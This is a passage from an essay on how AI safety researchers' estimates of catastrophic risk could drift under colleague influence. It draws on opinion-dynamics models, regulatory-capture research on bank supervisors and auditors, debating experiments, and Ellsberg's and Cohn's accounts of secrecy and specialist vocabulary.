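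This happened without any argument, friendship or authority, but the students were not necessarily foolish to revise their estimates. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates, an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use in their analysis. If the variance falls while the average estimate stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average.

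Suppose two forecasters expect 2 and 6 serious AI incidents next year, and the true number turns out to be 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. If they talk first and both settle on 4, that average falls to 1, but the average of their forecasts is still 4, which is off by one. Anyone who consults them after they talk no longer sees the range from 2 to 6, which contained the true number, and their agreement on 4 makes them sound as if they know the answer.

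So a researcher might improve her own estimate by moving it towards her colleagues' estimates and still leave the public worse informed, because twenty employees who all say 5% may look like twenty independent judgments when they amount to far fewer.

Other research is more favourable to social influence. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) questions the Zürich result, partly because earlier studies had found that showing people one another's estimates or arguments improved accuracy. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a game in which groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds, and the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a scale of 100. These were individual errors, which the identity above suggests would fall.

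Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They reanalyzed four experimental datasets with 2,885 participants in all. Whether influence helped depended on how much a few people dominated the exchange and on how the group's first guesses were distributed. Nobody can check the second condition for catastrophic risk, since that would require knowing roughly what the true risk is.

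The laboratory questions also had answers that someone could look up, and the experiments took minutes. Lorenz and colleagues suppose that people follow one another even more on questions with no established answer, but their experiment did not test that or show how long a change in opinion would last among people who work together for years.

### A year with a roommate

College roommates provide a better test of lasting influence, because they live together for months and often do not choose each other. In *College roommates have a modest but significant influence*, Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020) surveyed first-year students at two American universities in the summer before they arrived and again the following spring. The analysis included 1,641 students, according to *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (Ellwood, 2021). The universities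 had matched the roommates on practical preferences such as smoking and room type, which largely rules out that they agreed because they had picked each other for their politics. Colleagues are harder to study because they chose the same employer, and may have done so because they already shared similar views.

The students placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right. Three-quarters gave the same answer at the beginning and end of the year. Of the 24% who changed, 56% became more conservative and 44% more liberal. A roommate's views at the beginning of the year helped predict a student's views at the end, even after the researchers controlled for the student's own starting position. In *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021), the lead researcher says students became "a little more" conservative or liberal, depending on the roommate.

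This is good evidence that close company can change what people report about their convictions, in either direction, without any institution trying to change them. It also suggests that a year of close company usually changes little, though a five-point scale would miss small changes and the survey covered only the first year of college, in 2009–2010. However, *Neither influence nor selection*, an analysis of political orientation and friendship in two other student projects, found neither that friends influenced each other's politics nor that students chose friends by their politics.

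Colleagues may influence a safety researcher's views more than a roommate influences a student's politics. The researcher has a whole team around her, its members are experts on AI risk, and the subject comes up at work, whereas a student can go a whole year without discussing politics with a roommate. But she may also be less easily swayed, because she is older and has probably thought harder about AI risk than most eighteen-year-olds have about ideology.

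### Two percent a week

Mathematical models help show how influence too weak to notice in any one conversation could add up. In the standard model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including her own. The weights reflect how much attention she pays to each person and stay the same from round to round.

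Suppose that the researcher's estimate is 30% and all her colleagues say 5%. Every week she gives a weight of 98% to her own current view and 2% to theirs, which means that she moves 2% of the remaining distance towards them. These numbers are invented. DeGroot's model averages probabilities directly, but averaging log-odds fits better with the way evidence adds up, so the weekly rule here is:

new log-odds = 0.98 × her current log-odds + 0.02 × her colleagues' log-odds

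Her log-odds start at −0.85 and her colleagues' are at −2.94, a gap of 2.10. After 50 weeks, 36% of that gap (0.98^50) remains, or 0.76. Her log-odds are then −2.18, a probability of about 10%. After 100 weeks, her probability is 6.5%.

In the first week, her estimate falls from 30% to 29.1%, a change too small for anyone, including her, to detect. If asked a year later what had changed her mind, she couldn't point to a particular conversation, and might well credit the most impressive test result she had seen in the meantime.

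The result depends heavily on the 2% weekly rate, which does not come from any study of AI researchers. At half a percent a week, the researcher's estimate would still be near 16% after 100 weeks. The roommate study suggests that 2% may be too fast for settled convictions. At that rate, a student would move almost two-thirds of the way toward her roommate's politics in a year. That is hard to reconcile with the 76% of students whose answers did not change, even allowing for the many whose roommates already agreed with them. The result also depends on the scale. If the researcher averaged percentages instead of log-odds, her estimate would be about 14% after 50 weeks instead of 10%.

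The example also assumes that she has no influence on her colleagues. Suppose instead that she has nine colleagues and that all ten people behave as she does, each giving 2% of the weight to the other nine. The group eventually agrees on about 6%. Her estimate has fallen by 24 percentage points and her colleagues' estimates have risen by one. All ten people are equally stubborn, but her estimate moved further because she was listening to more people who disagreed with her.

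### An anchor to the first opinion

In DeGroot's model, a group whose members all keep listening to one another ends in complete agreement, which real groups seldom reach. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen modified the model so that people can keep giving weight to their initial opinions. Each person has a susceptibility between 0 and 1. A person at 1 follows DeGroot's rule exactly, and a person at 0 never changes her opinion. In between, her initial opinion keeps a fixed share of the weight over time.

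With a susceptibility of 0.98, the researcher's weekly rule becomes:

new log-odds = 0.98 × (0.98 × current + 0.02 × colleagues') + 0.02 × initial

Each week, her colleagues' estimate of 5% pulls the researcher's estimate down with a weight of 0.0196, and her own initial estimate of 30% pulls it back up with a weight of 0.02. Because the weights are nearly equal, her estimate settles about halfway between the two in log-odds, at −1.89, or roughly 13%.

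| Weeks | Without an anchor | With susceptibility 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| 25 | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 13.4% |
| Eventually | 5% | 13.2% |

The two models' predictions are almost indistinguishable for the first ten weeks and differ mainly in where opinions settle. A survey of recent hires therefore could not show whether their views would eventually match the company's completely or whether some disagreement would last.

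Small differences in susceptibility have large effects. With a susceptibility of 0.99, the researcher would settle just below 10%, and with 0.90, near 24%. The model doesn't explain what holds a person to her first opinion. It could be an argument she still finds convincing, or an essay she published under her own name and would be embarrassed to retract. Embarrassment would hold her to her original estimate equally whether it was right or wrong, and would also slow her down if good evidence came along.

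### Counting the same evidence five times

Both models assume that the researcher keeps moving toward her colleagues' estimate of 5% for as long as she works there, even if they learn nothing new. This is odd, because by the second week she already knows their estimate, and hearing it again gives her no new evidence. Someone reasoning correctly would decide how much weight to give their opinion and adjust her estimate once.

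In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this mistake persuasion bias, meaning that people fail to allow for repetition in the information they receive. People can make it without any wish to please, when they are trying hard to learn from others but lose track of where the opinions they heard came from.

Suppose again, with the same invented numbers, that a model passes a safety test with a likelihood ratio of one half, which should take the researcher from 30% to about 18%. Over the following month, five colleagues separately tell her that they have become less worried. All five are thinking of that one test, but none of them mentions it, and she counts each opinion as a separate piece of evidence with the same strength. She halves her odds five times:

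0.43 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.013

Her estimate is now about 1.3%. The test justified subtracting 0.69 from her log-odds, but she has subtracted 3.47. The other 2.77 is drift, even though she behaved throughout like someone with an open mind.

If the five colleagues had each run an independent test of the same strength, 1.3% would have been the correct answer. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and only the origin of the opinions differs. She could learn where the opinions came from by asking each colleague what had changed his mind, but people in an office rarely question each other about a passing remark. The origin is harder to trace when opinions circulate. She might tell one colleague that the test reassured her, he might tell a second that people on her team feel reassured, and the second might pass this on to her as news.

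In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, persuasion bias also makes a person's influence on the group depend on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is, because people hear a well-connected person's view repeatedly and by several routes. At a developer, a manager who attends every team's meetings could therefore shape the group's risk estimate more than the engineer who ran the test. Persuasion bias also causes opinions on many separate issues to line up along a single spectrum, as political views do between left and right. For example, whether a model might deceive its testers and whether a rival company is reckless are separate questions, but in such a group, knowing someone's answer to one would help you guess her answer to the other.

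### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the models, the colleagues' opinions are given, but a real researcher hears only what colleagues choose to say. *A normative theory of luck* makes the general point that when people feel uncomfortable going against the crowd, the opinions they express can reinforce one another and stop reflecting what they privately believe. Some of the colleagues who say 5% might think 20% and assume they are alone, in which case the researcher would be drifting towards a consensus that doesn't exist.

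The researcher also partly chooses whom she listens to. The weights in the models are fixed, but a real person may come to trust her colleagues more as she grows to like them or to see herself as one of them. People outside the company matter as well. Suppose her estimate, measured in log-odds, moves 2% of the way towards her colleagues' 5% each week and 1% of the way towards the 50% given by some old friends. It would settle at about 12%, not 5%. If she stopped seeing those friends because the new job took up her evenings, her estimate would start to fall again, even if her colleagues said nothing new.

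The models contain no evidence about AI, so they would give the same curve whether the true risk was 1% or 60%. A researcher's estimate could also follow that curve if they learned something reassuring every few weeks, and a team's average could follow it if its most worried members kept resigning. A falling estimate that fits the curve is therefore very weak evidence of social influence.

Estimates can drift upward in the same way. If someone starts at 5% among people who say 30%, and closes 2% of the gap in log-odds each week, she reaches about 17% after 50 weeks and 25% after 100. Persuasion bias also raises estimates as easily as it lowers them. A worrying result with a likelihood ratio of two should move a person from 30% to 46%, but if she hears about it from five friends and counts it five times, she ends up at 93%. If she then joined a developer where everyone says 5%, her estimate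 would start to drift back down, and she might attribute both changes to good conversations with clever people.

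## What bank supervisors and auditors show about identity, status and friendship

How far a researcher moves toward her colleagues' view depends on how much weight she gives it. The researcher who closed 2% of the gap each week would have got just as far in half the time if she had closed 4%. DeGroot's model takes that weight as given, and Kwak's account of cultural capture is largely an attempt to explain what increases it.

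He names three mechanisms. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as part of their own group (identity), someone they look up to (status) or someone they know socially (relationships). In his example, an agency employee meets a lawyer who represents a Wall Street bank. The two went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children attend the same school. Any one of these facts alone could sway the employee, though none has much to do with whether the lawyer is right.

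### What the experiments measured

Experimenters often study the effect of belonging to a group by sorting people at random or by a trivial trait and watching how they treat one another. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Participants in another trusted members of their own group more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army also trusted their own platoon more than other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random.

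Status can be just as arbitrary. In another experiment, participants believed that a trivia quiz had identified some of them as "stars". The label was effectively random, but other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also mentions a society in which people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs, though skill at catching turtles is no guide to skill in politics. He thinks the wealth and mathematics of high finance gave it a similar advantage. Regulators who couldn't follow the new statistical models of bank risk had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were wrong and new methods that famous economists supported.

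Kwak's evidence on relationships includes a study of supermarket cashiers. A cashier's speed depended on how fast the cashiers directly behind her worked, but only if she often shared shifts with them. Kwak infers that she cared what they thought of her, since they could watch her and she would see them again. He also quotes the finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a 2009 meeting with US Treasury officials more sympathetic to them and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak went to a similar meeting a few months later and notes that cookies were the only material benefit.

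These experiments measured generosity, trust and effort. None tested whether people changed their minds about a question of fact, so the inference from treating someone well to believing him is mostly Kwak's own. Trust is the most plausible link, because someone who trusts a colleague more will treat what that colleague says as stronger evidence.

Suppose a colleague tells the researcher that he looked into a worrying test result and found no problem. If he is a near-stranger, she might give his report a likelihood ratio of 0.7 (these numbers are also invented), which lowers her probability that there is a problem from 30% to 23%. If he is a friend, she might give it a ratio of 0.5, which lowers her probability to 18%. The difference is warranted if she has often seen the friend be right. If she only likes him more, the extra five-point drop is belief drift, though she would sincerely say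 she was following the evidence.

### "I'm one of you"

In 2010, staff who were setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new US agency, visited a major financial institution. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named the agency that regulated the bank. Kwak, who tells the story, explains that a large bank's main regulator usually stations examiners on site. This examiner presumably saw the bank's staff every day.

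A single remark is weak evidence, and the examiner may have meant only "I work in this building". Still, it was an odd way for a government official to describe herself in front of other officials, and it might alert an agency to a problem. If a safety researcher said the same thing to visiting outside evaluators, it would not be a warning sign, because the company really does employ her.

Kwak gives two reasons why financial regulators tended to identify with banks. First, so many people moved between the agencies and the industry that he calls regulators and bank representatives "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". Second, before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau existed, no federal agency's main job was to protect consumers, so people rarely became bank regulators for that purpose. He contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, which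 attracts people who already care about the environment and expect to defend it against industrial companies.

A developer's safety team probably recruits more like the EPA does, because people who worry about AI have an obvious reason to apply. Their sense of purpose may protect them from capture. But the EPA's staff can see the companies they regulate as opponents, whereas a developer may sincerely tell its researchers that it shares their purpose. Bank regulators were in a similar position. Kwak told ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, that before the crisis most of them saw their mission as protecting banks and extending the free flow of capital. This matched the banks' mission so well that the two sides felt they were working together.

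*ProMarket* also describes how such an arrangement looked from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which in 2009 asked David Beim of Columbia University to investigate how it supervised banks. Beim wrote that a number of people thought supervisors showed "excessive deference" to the banks and so looked for problems less aggressively. Later, an examiner named Carmen Segarra concluded that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she secretly recorded her supervisor trying to change her mind. "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" he asked. The New York Fed fired her soon afterwards, and she sued, alleging that her finding was the reason.

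The recording shows the supervisor pressing Segarra to change her conclusion, but it doesn't reveal whether the supervisor privately thought Goldman's rules were adequate. Segarra held to her view. If she had given way in writing while privately disagreeing, her report would have been wrong even though her beliefs hadn't drifted.

### Kwak's conditions at an AI developer

Kwak lists five conditions that should make cultural capture especially important. The last column below is a judgment about a typical developer, not a finding.

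| Condition | Banks and their regulators | An AI developer and its safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides resemble each other | Same schools, overlapping careers | Very strong, since they are colleagues |
| The industry has a social purpose that the overseer can identify with | Economic growth, wider home ownership | Strong, especially where the company treats safety as part of its purpose |
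| The industry has high status | Wealth, glamour, Nobel laureates | Strong, though the companies have prominent critics |
| The two sides have many social ties | Shared networks, frequent meetings | Very strong |
| The issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who benefits | Derivatives, models of bank risk | Complex, but the researcher is an expert herself |

The fifth condition, complexity, fits safety researchers least well. It matters in Kwak's account because people who can't judge an argument judge it by who is making it. A safety researcher can often read the code and run the test again, so she has less need to rely on anyone's reputation. That advantage mostly disappears when the question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

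Kwak also thinks that cultural influence matters more where bribery is difficult. An industry that can buy the decisions it wants has little reason to influence anyone's sense of identity. On this reasoning, an AI developer hardly needs subtler methods, because it can legally pay its researchers as much as it likes. But colleagues can influence each other without planning to, and they can become friends however well they are paid.

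Kwak told *ProMarket* that cultural capture was likely in technology, because people see the industry as the future and the subject is very technical. He added that technology companies often face organized opponents, such as the telecom companies that fought them over net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all internet traffic alike. Finance had few such opponents. Early in 2011, the head of the US agency writing new rules for derivatives said that probably more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. The meetings of a researcher at an AI developer may be even more one-sided, since most are with colleagues.

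The five conditions come from Kwak's reading of one industry before one crisis, and he doesn't test whether industries that meet more of them suffer more capture. He also grants that academic finance, and presidents who appointed officials already opposed to regulation, explain much of what happened. The close fit between the conditions and AI developers is a good reason to look for belief drift there, but we can't use it to estimate how large the drift is.

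### Dutch supervisors and the word "we"

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, surveyed supervisors at the two Dutch agencies that oversee finance. The central bank monitors the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the other agency monitors how financial firms behave. Both researchers worked at the central bank. All supervisory staff received an anonymous questionnaire, and the analysis covers 254 people. Veltrop and de Haan don't report what share of the staff this was.

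The study measured supervisors' social identification with the financial sector by adapting a scale previously used on university alumni. Supervisors rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and another was about whether they usually say "we" or "they" when talking about the sector. The average score was 3.22, slightly toward disagreement. Identification with their own agency averaged 4.83, and with the profession of supervisor 4.47. The typical supervisor therefore did not identify with the sector, and the study compares supervisors who identified with it slightly more or slightly less.

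Supervisors also rated their own performance, including whether they adequately completed their duties. They were asked to give the rating their boss would give, which was meant to discourage flattering answers.

The estimates below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. The last column gives rough equivalents in years or points on the seven-point scales.

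| Relationship | Estimate | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years in finance and identification with finance | 0.18 | 6.4 more years, 0.18 points more identification |
| Identification with finance and performance | −0.17 | 1 point more identification, 0.12 points lower performance |
| Earlier years in finance and performance, by way of identification | −0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to −0.01) | 6.4 more years, 0.02 points lower performance |

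These figures come from the paper's tables. In the text, the second estimate is 0.18, without the minus sign, and the interval ends at −0.02.

All three effects are in the direction that Veltrop and de Haan predicted, but the third is tiny. Two supervisors whose careers in finance differed by more than six years would be expected to differ in performance by a fiftieth of a point through this route, which is too little to justify an agency turning down an experienced banker.

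The second estimate also depends on a statistical adjustment. Without it, the correlation between identification with finance and performance is −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The harm appears only after adjusting for how strongly people identify with being a supervisor. Supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their profession, and those who identified with their profession rated their own performance higher, which hid the harm. Based on the published correlations, this adjustment alone changes the figure from −0.05 to about −0.16. The adjusted figure is probably the right one for asking whether identifying with finance does damage, because it compares supervisors who are equally attached to their profession. But because the unadjusted correlation is close to zero, an agency couldn't find its weak performers just by looking for supervisors who identify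 with finance.

Belief drift would most naturally show up as identification with the industry that grows while someone is in the job. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors' identification with the industry was unrelated to their length of service at the agency, but their own table shows that longer-serving supervisors identified with finance somewhat more (0.14, statistically significant). This may be the most relevant number in the paper for AI researchers, because many of them arrive from a university with no earlier career in the industry and could come to identify with it later. However, the survey took place only once, and supervisors who liked the industry may have stayed longer in a job that kept them near it.

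The measure of performance is weak too. Self-ratings averaged 6.06 out of 7, which makes it hard to tell good supervisors from bad ones, and their correlation with formal yearly evaluations was only 0.17. Those evaluations might also be skewed, because a boss who had come to see things as the banks do might rate a lenient supervisor highly. The survey had no questions about how lenient the supervisors had been or how risky they thought the banks were. It therefore links a sense of belonging to self-rated performance, and any link to beliefs about risk is an inference.

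The result is also hard to apply to AI because a safety researcher's employer is the company whose models she tests. The Dutch questionnaire could measure loyalty to the agency separately from loyalty to the industry, and loyalty to the agency went with slightly better performance. At an AI developer, the same loyalty that makes a researcher work hard might also bias her judgment, so a similar survey there might find that the two effects cancel out.

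### A profession to belong to

The most encouraging result in the Dutch survey is that identifying with finance went with lower performance mainly among supervisors who identified weakly with their own profession. Supervisors rated statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". Among those who scored low (one standard deviation below average), each extra point of identification with finance went with performance about a quarter of a point lower, while among those who scored high, it made almost no difference. The indirect effect of an earlier career in finance was −0.07 for low scorers, with an interval of −0.14 to −0.02, and −0.01 for high scorers, with an interval that includes zero.

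Veltrop and de Haan argue that this result is more reliable than the others. People whose mood or temperament leads them to answer every question in a similar way can create a false correlation between two scales, but they tend to hide an interaction of this kind rather than create one. Veltrop and de Haan suggest that agencies try to strengthen professional identity. The survey can't show that this would work, because it didn't test the effect of changing anyone's identity.

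Supervisors who identified more with their profession also tended to feel closer to finance (the two scales had a correlation of 0.40). A supervisor could feel at home among bankers and still do the job well, provided they also had a strong sense of what a supervisor is supposed to do.

AI safety research probably doesn't give its members a similar sense. Dutch supervisors have a public mandate and an agency behind them. Safety research is a young field whose members have no license to lose, and some of the best-known work for developers. A researcher who strongly identifies with "safety people" may be thinking of her own team. In that case, her professional identity would add little protection unless the field as a whole expected its members to be difficult when the evidence called for it.

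Auditors are a useful comparison because the company they examine pays them. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, begin by noting that a standards board had named familiarity with the client as one of five threats to an auditor's independence, but that an auditor who doesn't know a client well can't understand what she is auditing. Safety researchers face a sharper form of this dilemma, because an outsider can't easily find out how a model was trained, and the people who can explain it are the ones whose influence might be a concern.

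The accounting researcher Tim Bauer, in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, cites Bamber and Iyer's work for the idea that identifying with a client may threaten independence and that a strong professional identity may reduce the threat. Drawing on social identity theory, he adds that the professional identity has to be active at the time. A researcher may think of herself mainly as a scientist when she presents a paper to other scientists, and mainly as a colleague when she is asked to approve a launch. A questionnaire about how much her profession means to her, filled in at another time, would not show which identity is active when she makes that decision.

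Two surveys in Sweden suggest something similar. Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors outside the four biggest firms for *Auditors' identification with their clients*. The answers were consistent with their predictions that auditors who identify with a client are more willing to accept its preferred accounting treatment and more prone to other lapses in audit quality. An auditor can accept a treatment while still thinking the client is wrong, so the result is more about decisions than beliefs.

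Neidermeyer (2017) reports the other survey, of 198 auditors. Auditors were less objective when they saw the client's managers as transformational leaders, meaning leaders who inspire people with a vision. Identification with the client explained only part of this. So an impressive chief executive might sway a researcher who has never thought of herself as a company person. A strong professional identity might not help her much, because some of the influence doesn't depend on feeling that she belongs.

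### Fifteen minutes on one side of an argument

None of these surveys can show that a person's position changed their beliefs. The supervisors and auditors weren't assigned to their jobs at random, and nobody asked them about checkable facts. Competitive debating solves both problems, partly because the organizers assign each team's side at random.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran experiments with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the debaters learned the topic and their side, then had fifteen minutes to prepare without doing any research. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them to estimate the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement concerned the share of British people in a 2018 poll who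 thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, and they divided money between charities. Accurate estimates of either kind could win them a cash prize.

The two sides held the same factual beliefs before the tournament, but after fifteen minutes of preparation their beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe whatever helped its case. Their confidence in the strength of the two sides differed by 5.9 points. These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and roughly a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. On average, the assigned side made no significant difference to how participants divided money between the charities.

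An hour of listening to the opposing case didn't remove the effect. Debaters reported more good arguments for the other side than they had before the debate, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Making the prize for accuracy ten times larger made no clear difference. Schwardmann and colleagues found that experienced and successful debaters were less prone to shift their factual beliefs, but just as prone to become confident in their side. The tournament judges correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so apparently a community can know about this bias and still have it.

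Part of the explanation is simply that people who have to argue for a position spend their time finding arguments for it, and then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. This resembles the persuasion bias of a researcher who counts one test result five times, except that these people selected the evidence themselves.

These results apply to AI developers better than most findings do, because writing about risk often means arguing a side. An employee who drafts the case that a model is safe enough to release spends weeks looking for reasons that it is. The effect should also work in the other direction. A colleague assigned to break the model before outsiders do spends those weeks collecting reasons for alarm, and might come to overestimate the danger. If so, the beliefs of two safety researchers with the same employer, friends and managers could drift in opposite directions because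 of their assignments.

The size of the effect is less worrying, at least for a single assignment. In the online tournaments, judges with no side to argue answered the same factual questions, and their average fell about midway between the two teams' averages. Each side had therefore moved about half the gap, or 3.6 percentage points, which is roughly 0.14 in log-odds near 50%. The same change in log-odds would lower a researcher's probability estimate from 30% to 27%. The debaters received a new random side in every round, so we don't know whether a tenth safety case would move a researcher as much as the first. They were also playing a game that ended within an hour, and few of them had careers that depended on the answer.

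### When the people doing harm would be your friends

A researcher who concludes that her employer is endangering the public also has to conclude that the people she eats lunch with are helping to do it. The better she knows them, the more unpleasant this is. Deciding that the company is careful causes her no such discomfort, so she may look harder for flaws in an alarming argument than in a reassuring one.

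A small difference in scrutiny could matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she receives one alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 2 and one reassuring result with a ratio of one half. Together they should leave her at 30%. But she finds reasons to doubt the alarming one and treats its ratio as 1.5, so she ends up at 24%. After five such pairs she is at about 9%, although the evidence was balanced. She would find it hard to believe that she was biased, because she read every alarming result and raised her estimate each time.

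Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they can relieve it by changing their beliefs. Kwak applies the idea to a regulator who sees herself as protecting ordinary people but keeps siding with banks. She can resolve the conflict by deciding that free markets are good for ordinary people. In a classic 1959 experiment, people paid one dollar to tell others that a dull task was enjoyable later rated the task more highly than people paid twenty. The usual explanation is that the people paid twenty dollars already had a good enough reason for saying it. This implies that a very well-paid researcher might feel less need to persuade herself that her company is doing good.

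Friendship won't affect everyone equally. Some people are comfortable telling a friend he is wrong, and it also matters which friends a researcher has. If she spends her time with other safety staff, most of the people she likes are trying to reduce the danger, and she can think well of them while disapproving of the company. The pressure should be stronger if she is close to the engineers who build the models or the executives who decide when to release them.

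People can also like someone and still judge what they do harshly. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes his work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tries to persuade AI companies to adopt inexpensive safety measures. He talks to company staff constantly and considers many of them intelligent and well-meaning, but he still describes the companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

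Shlegeris accepts that people in his position can become too friendly to the companies, but he thinks the contact also improves his judgment. Company staff know the subject, so they notice when he bluffs, and they often teach him something. Campaigners who address the general public get much less of this correction. He calls his view unsettled, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his way of working keeps him honest. He distinguishes between advising a company from outside and working for one, which he believes carries "substantial risks" for a person's judgment.

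Below the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, gave a harsher explanation for moderate people's estimates of AI risk. He argued that estimates such as the 5% in a well-known report came from the wish to sound reasonable in a particular social circle. Other commenters corrected his description of one step in the report, and he accepted the correction. Another commenter objected that mistakes often look obvious only once everyone knows the answer. Yudkowsky's explanation could be right, but someone who reasoned carefully from the evidence of the time might also have reached 5%.

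## Inside information, shared vocabulary and shifting standards

Two years of work at an AI developer could change a researcher's estimate of the danger even if she made no friends there. She reads results that she can't discuss outside, sees versions of models that the public never will, and learns to describe models in her team's terms. This can make her better informed, but it can also cause belief drift.

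### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

On 27 December 1968, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, met Henry Kissinger in a New York hotel to discuss Vietnam. Kissinger was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Towards the end of the meeting, Ellsberg gave Kissinger a warning he wished he had heard years before. Ellsberg sets it out at length in his memoir, *Secrets* (2002).

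Kissinger had often worked with top secret material, but he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above that level. Ellsberg told him to expect exhilaration and then, almost at once, embarrassment. For about two weeks, he would feel like a fool for having criticized presidents' decisions for years without knowing what the presidents knew. Once he was used to reading the material every day, he would forget ever having lacked it and start to think that everyone who still lacked it was a fool.

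After that he would stop learning from people without the clearances. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would have to ask whether they would say the same thing if they knew the secrets. Ellsberg said that people find this so exhausting that they give up "and just stop listening". Because they have to mislead outsiders about what they know, they come to treat outsiders as people to manage. Ellsberg had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. He said it takes two or three years to discover that the secret information is often wrong and leaves a great deal out.

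Kissinger listened soberly. Ellsberg later recalled that in 1970 he urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of its decisions on Vietnam. Kissinger doubted that he could learn anything from them, because the new administration made policy so differently. In the same conversation, Kissinger objected that some other people "didn't have clearances".

All of this is Ellsberg's own account, which he published after becoming famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review of the memoir in The Nation, cautions that his understanding of his relations with other people is open to question. Ellsberg's warning is more useful for describing how secrecy might affect judgment than for showing how often it does.

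A new researcher at an AI developer will soon find that some outside critics have their facts wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that she reads ten outside arguments for more concern in a year. Three depend on claims that she knows from internal results to be false, and she is right to ignore them. The other seven would hold up even if the critics had seen everything she has, and each is weak, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together, those seven should raise her probability that more concern is warranted from 10% to 28%. But sorting good arguments from bad ones takes effort, and if she concludes from the three bad ones that outsiders don't know enough to be worth reading, she stays at 10%.

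Honest learning would feel much the same to a researcher as cognitive capture. She would read the critics, notice that several were out of date, and become quicker to set them aside. Either way, she sincerely thinks the critics would agree with her if they knew what she knows, and sometimes they would. She can't easily check, because she isn't allowed to share the information with them.

A researcher who ignores outsiders loses a counterweight to her colleagues' views. This doesn't lower her estimate of risk by itself, since she would ignore outsiders' reassuring arguments too. But if she decides that her more worried old friends don't know enough to judge, their opinions no longer keep her estimate from falling, even if she still has dinner with them every week.

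Secret information doesn't always lead insiders to the same view, either. Ellsberg drafted questions about the war for Kissinger, and early in 1969 he read more than 500 pages of answers. The military commands and the embassy in Saigon were consistently more optimistic than the CIA and the civilian analysts in Washington. Pacifying the people whom the Communists controlled or contested would take 8.3 years even by the optimists' figures, and 13.4 years by the pessimists'. These officials all had access to secrets, but their views divided largely according to where they worked. They may have picked up their organizations' outlooks, or each organization may have seen a different part of the war.

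Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed that working at AI developers distorts safety researchers' judgment, partly by making them overrate inside knowledge. Ellsberg's warning came up again in a 2026 online discussion of this claim. One participant said the warning closely matched their own experience, and added that most employees of AI companies had been there for less than two or three years. On Ellsberg's timetable, those employees would not yet have discovered how limited their secrets are. Another participant largely agreed with Gao but pointed out that company staff could say their critics' judgment was distorted too.

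The comparison with government secrets probably overstates the problem, because a state may keep a document secret for decades, while developers release many of their models within months and outsiders can then test them. A researcher who has dismissed the critics therefore has regular chances to find out that they were right, provided she still reads their work.

### Learning to talk about nuclear war

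The effects of a new vocabulary may be harder to notice than the fact that one holds a secret. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy. The lecturers' calm discussion of nuclear war appalled and fascinated her, and she stayed for a year at a university center on defense technology and arms control to find out how they could think that way. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

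In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes learning a language in which "collateral damage" meant dead people and a "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. She reports that the more conversations she took part in, the less nuclear war frightened her. She suggests that the words had this effect because they were abstract, because they described a war from the point of view of the people who would launch it, and because mastering them made her feel that the weapons themselves were under control.

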